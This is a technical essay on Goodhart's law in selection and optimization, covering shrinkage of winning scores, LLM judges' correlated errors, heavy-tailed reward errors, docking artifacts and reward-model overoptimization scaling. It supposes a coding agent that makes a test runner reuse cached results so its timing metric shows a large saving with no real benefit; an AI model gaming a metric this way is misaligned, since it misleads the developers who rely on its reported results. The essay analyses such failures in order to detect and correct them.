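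Their remedy is Bayesian. The analyst writes down a prior distribution for the true values before seeing any estimates, and describes how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule then gives the expected true value of each option given all the estimates, and the analyst uses these revised values to choose. In the normal model with equal noise, the formula above gives the expected true value.

The correction works because the choice depends only on the estimates. The revised values already take all the estimates into account, so learning which option won adds no information, and the winner's revised value is still right on average. The original estimates lack this property because they are right on average only for a fixed true value, and the analyst knows the estimates, not the true values.

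These estimates assume that the prior is correct. If a designer believes the noise variance is 0.25 when it is really 1, they will multiply the winning score of 3.55 by 0.8 instead of 0.5 and expect 2.84, although the winner is worth only 1.77. If the designer has the right variances but puts the mean at 1 when it is 0, the formula gives 1 + 0.5 × 2.55, or about 2.27. Neither mistake changes the ranking of equally noisy candidates. But when the noise differs between candidates, or the decision is whether to replace something that already works, a wrong prior can also lead to the wrong choice.

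Several readers of lukeprog's essay objected that nobody knows which prior to use, and one suggested that the correction might merely hide old mistakes. Not knowing the prior is a serious problem for a one-off decision about an unfamiliar investment. It is less serious for a narrow task, where a system may produce thousands of similar candidates a week and a designer can estimate their mean and spread from data. However, an estimate from one population of candidates may not suit another.

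Hu and Tang tested how accurate such estimates are. They scored every rewrite on 600 questions not used for selection, to compare the winner's real advantage over the other rewrites in its round with its measured advantage. With 16 selection questions, the real advantage was between 1 and 51 percent of the measured one. The normal formula predicted this ratio with an average error of 0.064 and tended to overestimate it when the real effects were heavy-tailed. In another test, they estimated the ratio from a single run's records and used it to shrink the measured advantages. With 16 questions, this reduced the error in the winners' average advantage from about 5 points to 0.6.

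The same correction did not improve decisions over whole runs. In a pre-registered study, Hu and Tang took a prior from earlier pilot runs and accepted a rewrite only if its shrunken gain was positive. Those runs ended about 2 points worse than runs that accepted any measured gain, although the difference could be chance. On grade-school math problems, where the prior came from a single pilot run, they ended 5.7 points worse. The correction assumes fresh questions, but the loops reused the same ones every round, so the current instruction had already benefited from lucky errors on them. Shrinkage is therefore easier to defend as a correction to reported gains than as an acceptance rule in a loop that reuses its test. Some methods depend less on the prior. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that its method had less bias than existing methods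 on experiments at Meta, and that this held when the method's assumptions were substantially wrong.

### What narrowing the task does to the ratio

Narrowing a task can reduce the noise in its metric, because a narrow aim is often closer to something measurable and a designer may be able to combine several relevant measurements. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, suggests judging basketball ability by a weighted sum of height, athleticism, skill and experience instead of height alone. But a narrower range of inputs or actions also makes the candidates more alike. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and it lowers w by reducing Var(G), which is in the numerator.

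Suppose Var(G) starts at 1 and the noise variance at 0.5, and narrowing the task cuts Var(G) to 0.25. The table gives the results for best-of-100 selection, with scores and worth measured relative to the average candidate in each field.

| Field and metric | Var(G) | Noise variance | w | Winner's score | Winner's worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 3.07 | 2.05 |
| Narrow, same metric | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.17 | 0.72 |
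| Narrow, somewhat better metric | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.67 | 1.54 | 1.02 |
| Narrow, much better metric | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 1.37 | 1.14 |

Narrowing the field divides Var(G) by four, so the scores become more reliable than before only if the noise variance falls to less than a quarter of its old value. If the metric stays the same, two-thirds of the winner's excess score is noise, compared with one-third before. Even with the much better metric, selection gains less than in the broad field because the candidates differ less. But the average candidate in a narrow field may be much better to begin with, so the final choice isn't necessarily worse.

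Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the effect of restricted range on a language model used as a judge. The judge scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the correlation rose to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the original four apart. Much of the 0.47 came from differences between prompts, which don't help to choose among answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and choosing the judge's favorite achieved 21 percent of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought.

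The normal model predicts a figure close to that. In the model, the winner's worth is proportional to the correlation between metric and goal (the square root of w), so the share of the possible improvement that selection captures should equal that correlation. In a further test of five judges, the within-prompt correlations were 0.23, 0.27, 0.42, 0.47 and 0.70, and the judges captured 19, 24, 48, 44 and 69 percent of the possible improvement, respectively. A designer who knows the correlation among realistic candidates can therefore estimate the gain from selection fairly well, but a correlation measured on a benchmark full of easy failures will make the estimate far too high.

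Landesberg also tried to improve the metric for close comparisons. The judge gave identical scores to about two-thirds of the pairs. Asking it directly which of two answers was better raised the captured share from 21 to 61 percent on a set of 7,000 pairs. But in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, direct comparison did worse than separate scores. A metric that suits the narrow field may exist, but it needs testing on the choice the system will make.

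Studies of human reviewers suggest that restriction of range lowers reliability by varying amounts. Arbuzov describes a sample of 2,076 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health in which the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34 overall, but the estimate fell to zero among the top-ranked applications. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, caution that samples of similar quality will often produce an estimate of zero, so the zero doesn't prove that the reviewers' scores contained no information. The effect was smaller in job appraisals. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* found that restriction of range reduced the reliability of one type of rating collected for research by 13 percent and had no detectable effect on ratings collected for administrative use.

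Candidates can also become closer in quality without anyone changing the task, because a system's obvious faults disappear as it improves. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, a program that evolves better instructions for a language model, on sorting questions by type and bank customers' queries by purpose. When they started GEPA from its own best earlier result and gave it 16 validation questions, the measured gains were 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 questions, which cut the noise variance by a factor of about 16, the measured gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9.

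### Measuring the ratio and checking the winner

To estimate w, a designer can randomly sample the candidates the system ordinarily produces, before any selection, and measure the goal on each as accurately as the budget allows. The slope of the straight line that best predicts the goal from the metric is an estimate of w. Errors in measuring the goal make this estimate less precise but don't bias it, provided they are unrelated to the errors in the metric. If w is 0.5 and the goal is measured accurately, a sample of 100 gives a standard error of about 0.05.

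The designer can then replace each reported score with the average plus w times its excess over the average. In the best-of-100 example, this lowers the score from 3.55 to 1.77. The correction is accurate only on average, since an individual winner's worth still varies around that figure with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests optimizing one metric and estimating the winner's true value with a second metric whose errors are independent of the first's. Machine-learning researchers keep test data out of training for this reason. The winner probably had lucky errors on the first metric, but these have no bearing on its errors on the second, so the second score is right on average. This holds only if nobody uses the second score to select. If a team checks ten finalists and picks the one with the best second score, that score will also be too high.

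Hu and Tang ran such a check by scoring the starting instruction and the latest one on 64 fresh questions, which took about a tenth of the compute of a run with 16 selection questions. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Many of the gains are no bigger than that, and they estimate that confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

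The second measure fails if its errors are correlated with those of the first. Suppose the real savings from the coding agent's 200 changes average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 seconds. Random variation between runs adds an error with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. Quirks of the reference machine, which favor the same changes in every run, add a separate error with the same standard deviation. The variances are 100, 25 and 25, so w is 100/150, or 0.67. The best of the 200 changes will have a measured saving of about 33.6 seconds and a real saving of about 22.4.

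Timing the winner again on the same machine gives fresh run-to-run errors but keeps the machine's quirks. The expected result is 125/150 of the original score, or about 28 seconds. That looks like a successful check, but it is still more than 5 seconds too high, because timing the winner on an unrelated machine gives about 22.4 seconds on average. Similarly, a designer who estimates w from how well two rounds of timing on the reference machine agree will get 0.83 instead of 0.67, because both rounds contain the same error from the machine's quirks.

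Language models used as judges share many of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten small judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result. Using judges from different companies may not solve the problem. Three leading judges from different companies were each right more than 90 percent of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors. A different type of judge can also fail on the same cases. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge built as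 a decision model.

A less accurate second measure may be the better check if its errors are mostly unrelated to those of the first. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the leading judges and those of the small ones. The small judges would be poor at picking the best answer, but their separate mistakes largely average out over many winning answers, while an error shared with the leading judges does not.

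A designer cannot tell from the judges' scores alone how much error the judges share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If some answers were better than assumed and every judge underrated them by exactly the difference, the scores and the disagreements between judges would be unchanged. The designer therefore needs evidence from outside the group, such as cases with known answers.

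Noise in the outside evidence can look like an error that the judges share. If a designer measures every judge against one imperfect reference, a mistake in the reference makes all the judges look wrong in the same direction. Afrin and Shihab therefore use two references with independent errors. The designer calculates one judge's errors against the first reference and another judge's errors against the second, then takes the covariance between the two sets of errors. The references' own mistakes cancel on average, leaving only the error that the judges share. The method works best when the references are very different, such as an exact automatic test and a separate judge, because two similar language models would probably share errors of their own.

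## Checking for rare large errors among the top scores

Shrinking a high score toward the average works only if large errors are as rare as a normal distribution makes them. Suppose one of the coding agent's 200 changes makes the test runner store its results and reuse them whenever the program hasn't changed. The timing runs repeat the suite on an unchanged program, so the suite's median time drops from 600 seconds to 10. The planted faults change the program, so the tests still run and catch them, and the agent's change breaks no enforced limit. But developers save no time, because they run the suite after editing the program.

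With w = 0.67, the formula turns the measured saving of 590 seconds into an expected saving of about 390 seconds, but the real saving is zero. The measured saving is also 48 standard deviations above the average, which normal noise would never produce. The damage from such errors depends on how common they are and which candidates have them.

### Light and heavy tails

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error increases. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard formal definition, in which an error X is heavy-tailed if e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t above zero. Other errors are light-tailed.

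Under a normal distribution, an error above 8 standard deviations is about 50 billion times rarer than one above 4. If the probability of an error above x is instead 1/x³, an error above 2x is only eight times rarer than one above x.

With normal noise, a candidate with a very high score is usually good as well as lucky. But when the error is heavy-tailed and the goal is not, the score is more likely to come from one huge error, and the candidate may be quite ordinary.

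### Weak and strong Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze several error distributions. For each, they keep only the top fraction α of candidates by metric and calculate the correlation between metric and goal within that group as α shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation falls to about zero, which makes further optimization useless, and strong if it turns negative, which makes further optimization harmful.

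| Goal | Independent error | Effect of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, and the correlation falls very slowly |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | The goal rises, then stays level (weak) |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates (strong) |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation approaches 1 |
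| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation turns negative (strong) |

The goal stays level in the exponential case because exponential errors are memoryless, meaning that if an error exceeds a given size, the expected excess is the same whatever that size is. Once the cutoff is higher than any candidate could reach without error, good and bad candidates that pass it exceed it by the same amount on average. If the average error is 0.1, the average goal of the selected candidates rises to about 0.90 and stays there.

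Under a power law, the probability density of an error x falls in proportion to x^(−β), and an error known to exceed x averages (β − 1)/(β − 2) times x. The larger the error a candidate needs in order to pass, the further it tends to overshoot. For a high cutoff m, the expected score of a selected candidate with goal g is

E[M | M ≥ m, G = g] = m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

With β = 3.5 and a cutoff of 3, worthless candidates that pass have an average score of 5.0 and perfect ones average 4.3, so ranking the selected group by score tends to put the worthless candidates above the perfect ones. Raising the cutoff also makes the whole group worse. At a cutoff of 3, a perfect candidate is 2.8 times as likely to pass as a worthless one, but at a cutoff of 100 only 1.03 times as likely, so the selected group is almost a random sample.

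El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from this. If the metric and the goal have a correlation of ρ over all candidates, keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That threshold is 48 percent for a correlation of 0.9 and 14 percent for 0.99, and keeping the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures come from cases where the goal has an upper limit and the error does not. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the goal a power-law tail too, though a thinner one than the error's, the harm began only when they kept about one candidate in four million. Under the rule, they would have stopped at about one in 256 for the same correlation. A designer therefore needs to know something about both tails before using the rule.

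### When the error depends on the goal

Errors often cluster in particular kinds of candidates, although it is convenient to assume that they are independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a thicker tail where the goal value is lower. Stricter selection then drives the average goal value of the selected candidates toward minus infinity.

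Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop independence in two other settings. They also redefine the terms, so that "strong" means the goal falls to its minimum and "benign" means the goal reaches its maximum although the correlation fades. In their first setting, the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high cutoff m, the average goal of the selected candidates is about

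m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

If the goal and the error are jointly normal, the goal follows the same trend among the top scores as in an ordinary sample. When the goal varies more than the error, a + c is always positive and the goal keeps rising. When the error varies more, a + c can be negative, and selection then lowers the goal. But a + c is also the covariance between metric and goal, so the designer could see the negative correlation in any ordinary sample before optimizing anything.

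The second setting has an exponential goal and a power-law error that tends to be large where the goal is small. The average goal of the selected candidates falls roughly as 1/m^(b−1), where m is the cutoff and b now stands for how quickly the error's tail thins out. At a cutoff of 10, the average is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. The lighter tail lowers the average more in this example because a large error is then stronger evidence of a small goal. This is the opposite of what the independent cases suggest. A reviewer therefore needs to know which candidates get the large errors as well as how common those errors are.

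### High reward at almost no distance

Developers often train a language model to raise the score of a reward model while subtracting a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. The penalty is meant to limit how much the model can exploit the reward model's errors by keeping it close to its starting point. Kwa and colleagues prove that it fails to do so when those errors are heavy-tailed.

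Suppose a fraction 1/t³ of the starting model's outputs have a reward above t, for every t of at least 1. The outputs above t then have an average reward of 1.5t. If a changed model draws 1 percent of its outputs from those above t = 1,000, it gains about 15 in average reward at a distance of 0.15 nats from the starting model. If it instead draws one in 10,000 outputs from those above t = 100,000, it gains the same 15 at a distance of 0.0024 nats. No penalty proportional to distance can prevent this, because the distance shrinks toward zero while the gain stays the same. If the huge rewards are errors, the changed model is no more useful than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

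With light-tailed rewards, a small distance allows only a small gain. If the error is also independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty enough can raise the goal's value to any level. The theorem for heavy tails proves only that bad policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them.

They also tested two reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model and 16,000 chatbot outputs with the larger one. The rewards looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random strings. A direct search for high-scoring text found nothing dangerous. If a chatbot gave the search's best string in 1 percent of its responses, its KL divergence from the original model would rise by 13 nats and its average reward by about 0.02. The errors in these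 two reward models are therefore probably light-tailed, though no search can cover every possible string.

Light tails do not explain why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on the goal, and their simple example shows how this can happen. The goal is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The metric has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 for candidates with a goal between −1 and 1, and is exact for the rest. At very high cutoffs, nearly all the selected candidates come from the noisy group and have large errors, and their average goal never exceeds 1.

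### Artifacts in molecular docking

Drug discovery provides much better evidence about the top of a ranking, because chemists can test the molecules that score highest. A docking program fits a model of each molecule into a pocket of one protein, trying many positions and shapes, and scores the best fit. Chemists then make a few hundred of the high-ranking molecules and measure whether they bind. The task is narrow in its aim and its actions, since the program only ranks molecules for one protein, but the search can be huge. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports that chemists can now place orders for nearly 100 billion listed molecules and more than 4 trillion others not listed individually.

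To find out what a larger search does, chemists docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors, then drew random subsets of increasing size. The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in subset size, but the best score improved faster. When the chemists inspected the molecules with these best scores, they found that the scores came from gaps in the scoring method rather than unusually good fits. For the dopamine D4 receptor, many were bent into strained shapes that a real molecule would resist. For the sigma-2 receptor, the program had often placed hydrogen atoms wrongly or underestimated the energy needed to pull a molecule out of water.

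When the sigma-2 search reached 1.3 billion molecules, more than 98 of the top 100 had misplaced hydrogens. Beyond the top 100,000, these artifacts almost disappeared. Ordinary overestimates remained throughout the list, as expected from a noisy score.

### One artifact in a million

A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose that genuine scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that one molecule in a million is an artifact whose score is normally distributed with mean 6 and the same standard deviation. Higher scores are better in this model, although real docking programs use negative numbers for good fits.

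| Molecules searched | Artifacts in the library | Score of the 100th molecule | Artifacts in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 3.7 | 1 |
| 10 million | 10 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 100 million | 100 | 5.1 | 82 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 7.3 | 100 |

In a library of a million molecules, chemists who test the top 100 waste about one test on an artifact. In a library of a billion, they would almost certainly waste all 100. The best genuine molecule in the larger library scores about 6.1, better than any genuine molecule in the smaller one, but about 470 artifacts rank above it. The protein, the scoring method and the share of artifacts are the same in every row, so the task is equally narrow and only the size of the search changes.

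A molecule with score s has odds of 10^−6 × e^(6s − 18) to 1 of being an artifact. The odds are even at a score of 5.3. At 4.3, about one molecule in 400 is an artifact, and at 6.3, all but about one in 400 are.

Random samples reveal very little about this danger. A sample of 16,000 molecules has a 1.6 percent chance of containing an artifact, so its scores would almost always look normal. The scores in this model are formally light-tailed, because both groups are normally distributed. The tests on reward models therefore provide some evidence against a heavy tail, but only the direct search for high scores provides more than slight evidence against rare artifacts.

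### Is this regressional or extremal?

Shrinking the scores, the remedy for regressional Goodhart, would leave the artifacts at the top of the ranking. They could still be called regressional, since the population of molecules stays the same and selection picks out those with large errors in their favor.

The extremal label fits better. Below a score of about 5, a better score means a better molecule, but a score above about 5.6 nearly always means an artifact. This matches Manheim and Garrabrant's case in which the relation is fixed but the designer's model of it is too simple. The size of the library doesn't change the relation and only determines whether the search gets past the threshold.

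Real docking lists contain both failures. Shrinking the scores deals with the ordinary overestimates, but artifacts have to come off the list.

### Rescoring with a different method

The artifacts score well because of gaps in one scoring method, and another method may not have the same gaps. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tested this, and Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a post on a chemistry blog, describes the results. The researchers started from a search of 1.71 billion molecules against AmpC, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. Chemists had already made and tested more than 1,400 of the top molecules. The researchers rescored these with FACTS, a method that treats the effect of the surrounding water differently, and plotted the two scores against each other. Most of the real binders fell in one cluster. Of the 268 molecules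 outside it, 262 showed no activity even at a high concentration.

That result came from old data, so they tested 128 very high-scoring molecules that nobody had tried before. FACTS flagged 39 as likely artifacts, and none of those bound the target. Of the other 89, 51 did, so the filter would have raised the share of tests that found a binder from 40 to 57 percent. Zero binders in 39 tests is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent among flagged molecules, so the filter may occasionally discard a good one. Across nine targets, FACTS flagged between 7 and 19 percent of the top molecules, and for three of those targets the flagged group included one potent binder.

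The other 38 molecules that FACTS passed were inactive too, which is a reminder that a filter for artifacts does little about ordinary noise.

A second method that needs more computing isn't always better. Practical Fragments reports that GBMV, which needs more computing than FACTS, caught at most 24 artifacts and wrongly flagged nine real binders. AB-FEP, a detailed simulation of binding, caught 37 and flagged no real binders. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested AI models that predict the joint structure of a protein and a molecule. These models had done well on known binders, but they struggled to re-rank 2,340 molecules picked by docking that chemists had already tested against three proteins. A second method needs to be tested on top scorers whose true value has already been measured.

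### Larger searches can still find better molecules

Experiments favor screening more than a few million molecules, although the artifact model might suggest stopping there. For the enzyme AmpC, Mailhot and colleagues report that the share of tested molecules that worked rose from 2 percent with a library of 99 million to 25 percent with 1.7 billion and 37 percent with 13.2 billion. When they compared 187 picks from each of the two larger libraries, the larger one yielded 27 inhibitors above a fixed standard of potency and the smaller one yielded 11. This group knows AmpC unusually well, so the improvement may not be as large elsewhere.

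The evidence from the cannabinoid-2 receptor is weaker. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* (Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues, 2026) compared libraries of 7 million and 2.6 billion molecules. About 17 percent of the molecules tested from each library bound to the receptor (6 of 34 from the small library and 49 of 290 from the large one). The best molecule from the large library bound at least 14 times as tightly as the best from the small one. Some of the large library's molecules also activated or suppressed the receptor at very low concentrations, while none from the small library had a measurable effect on its function.

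Rachman and colleagues point out that 34 tests are too few for confidence. A result of 6 in 34 is compatible with a true rate between about 7 and 35 percent. They also docked the two libraries against different states of the receptor. The best of 290 molecules will also tend to beat the best of 34 even if the two groups are equally good. The study supports the claim that a larger search can find excellent molecules, but it doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from library size.

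These results don't contradict the artifact model, because the teams that benefited from the larger search expected its best scores to be suspect, and none simply tested the top of the raw list. Rachman and colleagues removed strained molecules, required certain contacts with the receptor and inspected the remaining candidates by eye. Mailhot and colleagues considered only negatively charged molecules, which are nearly the only kind that AmpC binds, and spread their picks over the top 1 in 250,000. In their experience, artifacts start to appear within the top 1 in a million.

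### How to inspect the top of a ranking

A reviewer can start by checking whether the best scores are implausibly high. The simplest way is to draw random subsets of the candidates, each ten times larger than the last, and plot the best score and the thousandth-best score against subset size. If the best score rises faster than the thousandth-best, artifacts are a likely reason. Where ordinary scores are close to normally distributed, the reviewer can also calculate what top scores to expect without artifacts. In the billion-molecule example, the hundredth-best score should be about 5.2, but it is 7.3. For the coding agent, the best of 200 changes should save about 34 seconds, so a saving of 590 seconds needs an explanation.

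The next step is to check what the top-scoring candidates have in common. *Molecular Dynamics-Guided Triage of Approved Drugs Against Escherichia coli Resistance Targets* found the same few large drugs at the top of lists for unrelated proteins, because the score favored molecules with more atoms. A shared feature unrelated to the goal strongly suggests a flaw in the metric and often shows how to repair it. *Filtering and Hit Picking*, a guide for users of the DOCK program, describes a limit on strain that its authors now usually apply during docking, so strained shapes never enter the ranking. Such repairs are worth making, but the metric may fail in a different way on the next protein.

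Rescoring the top candidates with a second method can catch artifacts that nobody has identified yet. The second method should depend on different assumptions from the first. The reviewer should plot both scores and look for a separate cluster instead of averaging them, because a very large false score can still produce a high average. For the coding agent, a good second measure is the suite's running time after a developer's real edit. The change that reuses stored results would save 590 seconds on the first measure but no time on the second.

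Finally, a team should measure the goal for candidates at several depths in the ranking. Suppose the chemists with the billion-molecule library take 20 molecules from each of five bands: ranks 1 to 100, 101 to 1,000, and so on down to 1,000,000. All 20 from the top band will be artifacts, along with about 16 from the second and hardly any from the rest. That makes about 36 artifacts in 100 picks, whereas the top 100 molecules would all be artifacts. The chemists would then know to look next in ranks 1,001 to 10,000, where 100 picks would contain only one or two artifacts.

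Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that for general-purpose AI, nobody can locate in advance the point where optimization starts to do harm. In a narrow task with a measurable goal, testing candidates at different depths in the ranking can locate it roughly after the search and before anyone relies on the winners, but this requires enough tests. If 10 percent of the candidates in a band are artifacts, a reviewer needs to check 29 chosen at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one artifact.

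When tests are too expensive, the designer can cap the metric, so that all scores above a certain level count as equal, and choose among them at random or by another criterion. This removes the incentive to pursue the most extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues warn that it can also misrepresent the goal. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would treat a large loss and a ruinous one as equal. A cap is safer where the goal itself levels off. Its level should come from tests at different depths, since a cap set above the point where artifacts dominate changes very little.

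## Deciding how hard to optimize

A designer can also avoid extreme cases by stopping the search before it reaches them. Stopping too soon misses better candidates that the metric could still have helped find, while stopping too late yields candidates whose high scores mean little. The best stopping point depends mainly on how much data went into the metric and how widely the system can search.

### Bends and breaks

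Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of the extremal effect, which call for different precautions. In one, model insufficiency, the designer's model misses a curve in the relation between metric and goal. Suppose the true relation between the goal value G and the score M is G = M − 0.05M², and the designer has only seen scores from 0 to 2. A straight line fits those cases well and predicts a goal value of about 9 at a score of 10. The true value there is 5, and it falls as the score rises further.

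In a change of regime, the relation stops holding at a boundary. For example, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Even a perfect model of wind speed within that layer would fail above it.

Accurate measurements near the top of the observed range can reveal a bend in the relationship between the proxy and the goal. The designer can then fit a better model, estimate where the peak lies, and optimize gradually with regular checks. But measurements below a sudden break can't show what happens above it. Demski and Garrabrant compare the extremal effect to extrapolation and the regressional effect to interpolation, and they caution that an optimizer's behavior can change sharply with little or no warning. If a break is possible, the designer therefore needs an enforced limit at the edge of the data.

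The circle example in *Goodhart Taxonomy* shows how much search it can take to cause a Goodhart failure. Suppose the metric and the goal are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and no candidate can lie more than 4 units from the average.

| Metric score | Candidates that score higher | Average goal at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 in 47 | 1.60 |
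| 2.9 | 1 in 1,200 | 2.08 |
| 3.5 | 1 in 200,000 | 1.67 |
| 3.9 | 1 in 2 billion | 0.74 |

The goal's value peaks at a score of about 2.9, which a search of roughly a thousand candidates will reach. Searching 200,000 candidates loses about a fifth of that peak value, and only a search of billions loses most of it.

### A formula for the rise and fall

Most later work on this question builds on the experiment by Gao and colleagues. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It labeled pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train metrics with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model then generated up to 60,000 answers to each instruction, and the researchers used each metric to select the highest-scoring one.

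They write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting system. For best-of-n, the gain in the gold score closely followed

R = d(a − bd),

where a and b are constants that depend on the metric. They chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it went on to predict the results for 60,000.

The slope of R is a − 2bd, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the figures are:

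| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 17 | 1.9 | 1.38 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,800 | 6.9 | 2.63 | 0.90 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The top of this curve is very flat. Any search of between 17 and 2,800 candidates achieves at least 90 percent of the possible gain, so a designer does not need to find the peak exactly. If its position is uncertain, erring toward fewer candidates also takes much less computation.

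Gao and colleagues suggest that the two constants reflect different Goodhart effects. The metric's score rises roughly in proportion to d. If noise were the only problem, the goal would too, but with a gentler slope, so they interpret the gap between the metric's slope and a as the regressional effect. They attribute b mostly to the extremal effect. This reading is tentative because they expect a causal failure to look like a regressional one in their data. They also expected no adversarial effect, since their models were not capable enough to manipulate a metric.

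The constant b became smaller as the metric's network grew, so larger metrics could be optimized further before results got worse. The size of the generator, the system that wrote the answers, mattered less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests, though only from two sizes, that the same stopping point might still work after the generator is upgraded.

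### How the stopping point grows with data

Gao and colleagues found that more training data improved the results, but they found no clean formula for the improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. Each possible answer has a true worth drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any one prompt makes a fraction p of all these answers relevant. People compare M pairs of answers, and the system may move at most K nats from where it started. Its average gain is then at most

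σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound combines two limits. First, a system that moves K nats can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most σ√(2K), however much it knows. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The designer knows nothing about any other answers, so choosing among those gains nothing on average. The best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, so with 2pM answers to choose from, the second limit is almost exactly σ√(2 log(2pM)).

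Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained metrics with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then used best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score each metric reached at any n. With the smallest metrics, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained almost as much, 99.0 percent, and the square root was clearly better only in the tests with larger metrics. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

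They used the gold scores to find each peak, so the experiment measures what a perfect stopping rule could achieve. A designer without gold scores still has to find the stopping point.

The formula does indicate how that point should move. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow like log(pM), because slower growth wastes data and faster growth risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the number of candidates can grow in proportion to pM, the number of relevant comparisons. The formula can't supply the first value of n, because nobody has measured p, which the researchers call a stylized quantity. But if a team measures that 100 candidates is about right with 10,000 comparisons, it could try about 1,000 with 100,000 similar comparisons. It should check the result, because the researchers prove that a system can come close to the bound only with √M in place of M.

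Collecting more data raises the second limit only modestly. The limit is about 3.6σ when 300 comparisons are relevant to a prompt and about 4.2σ when 3,000 are.

### Plateau or decline

The bound levels off when K exceeds what the data can support, whereas the gold score fell in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. The difference comes from the ideal metric used in the proof by Aouad and colleagues, which gives each answer its expected worth given all the comparisons. The average worth of whatever the system chooses then equals its average score, so searching harder for high scores can't make the choice worse on average. An answer unlike anything in the data gets an average score.

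Real metrics are not built this way, and they often give high scores to answers that the data don't cover. A decline in quality is a sign that the metric is overrating such answers. Extra search on a plateau only wastes computing time, but once a decline begins, it also makes the product worse.

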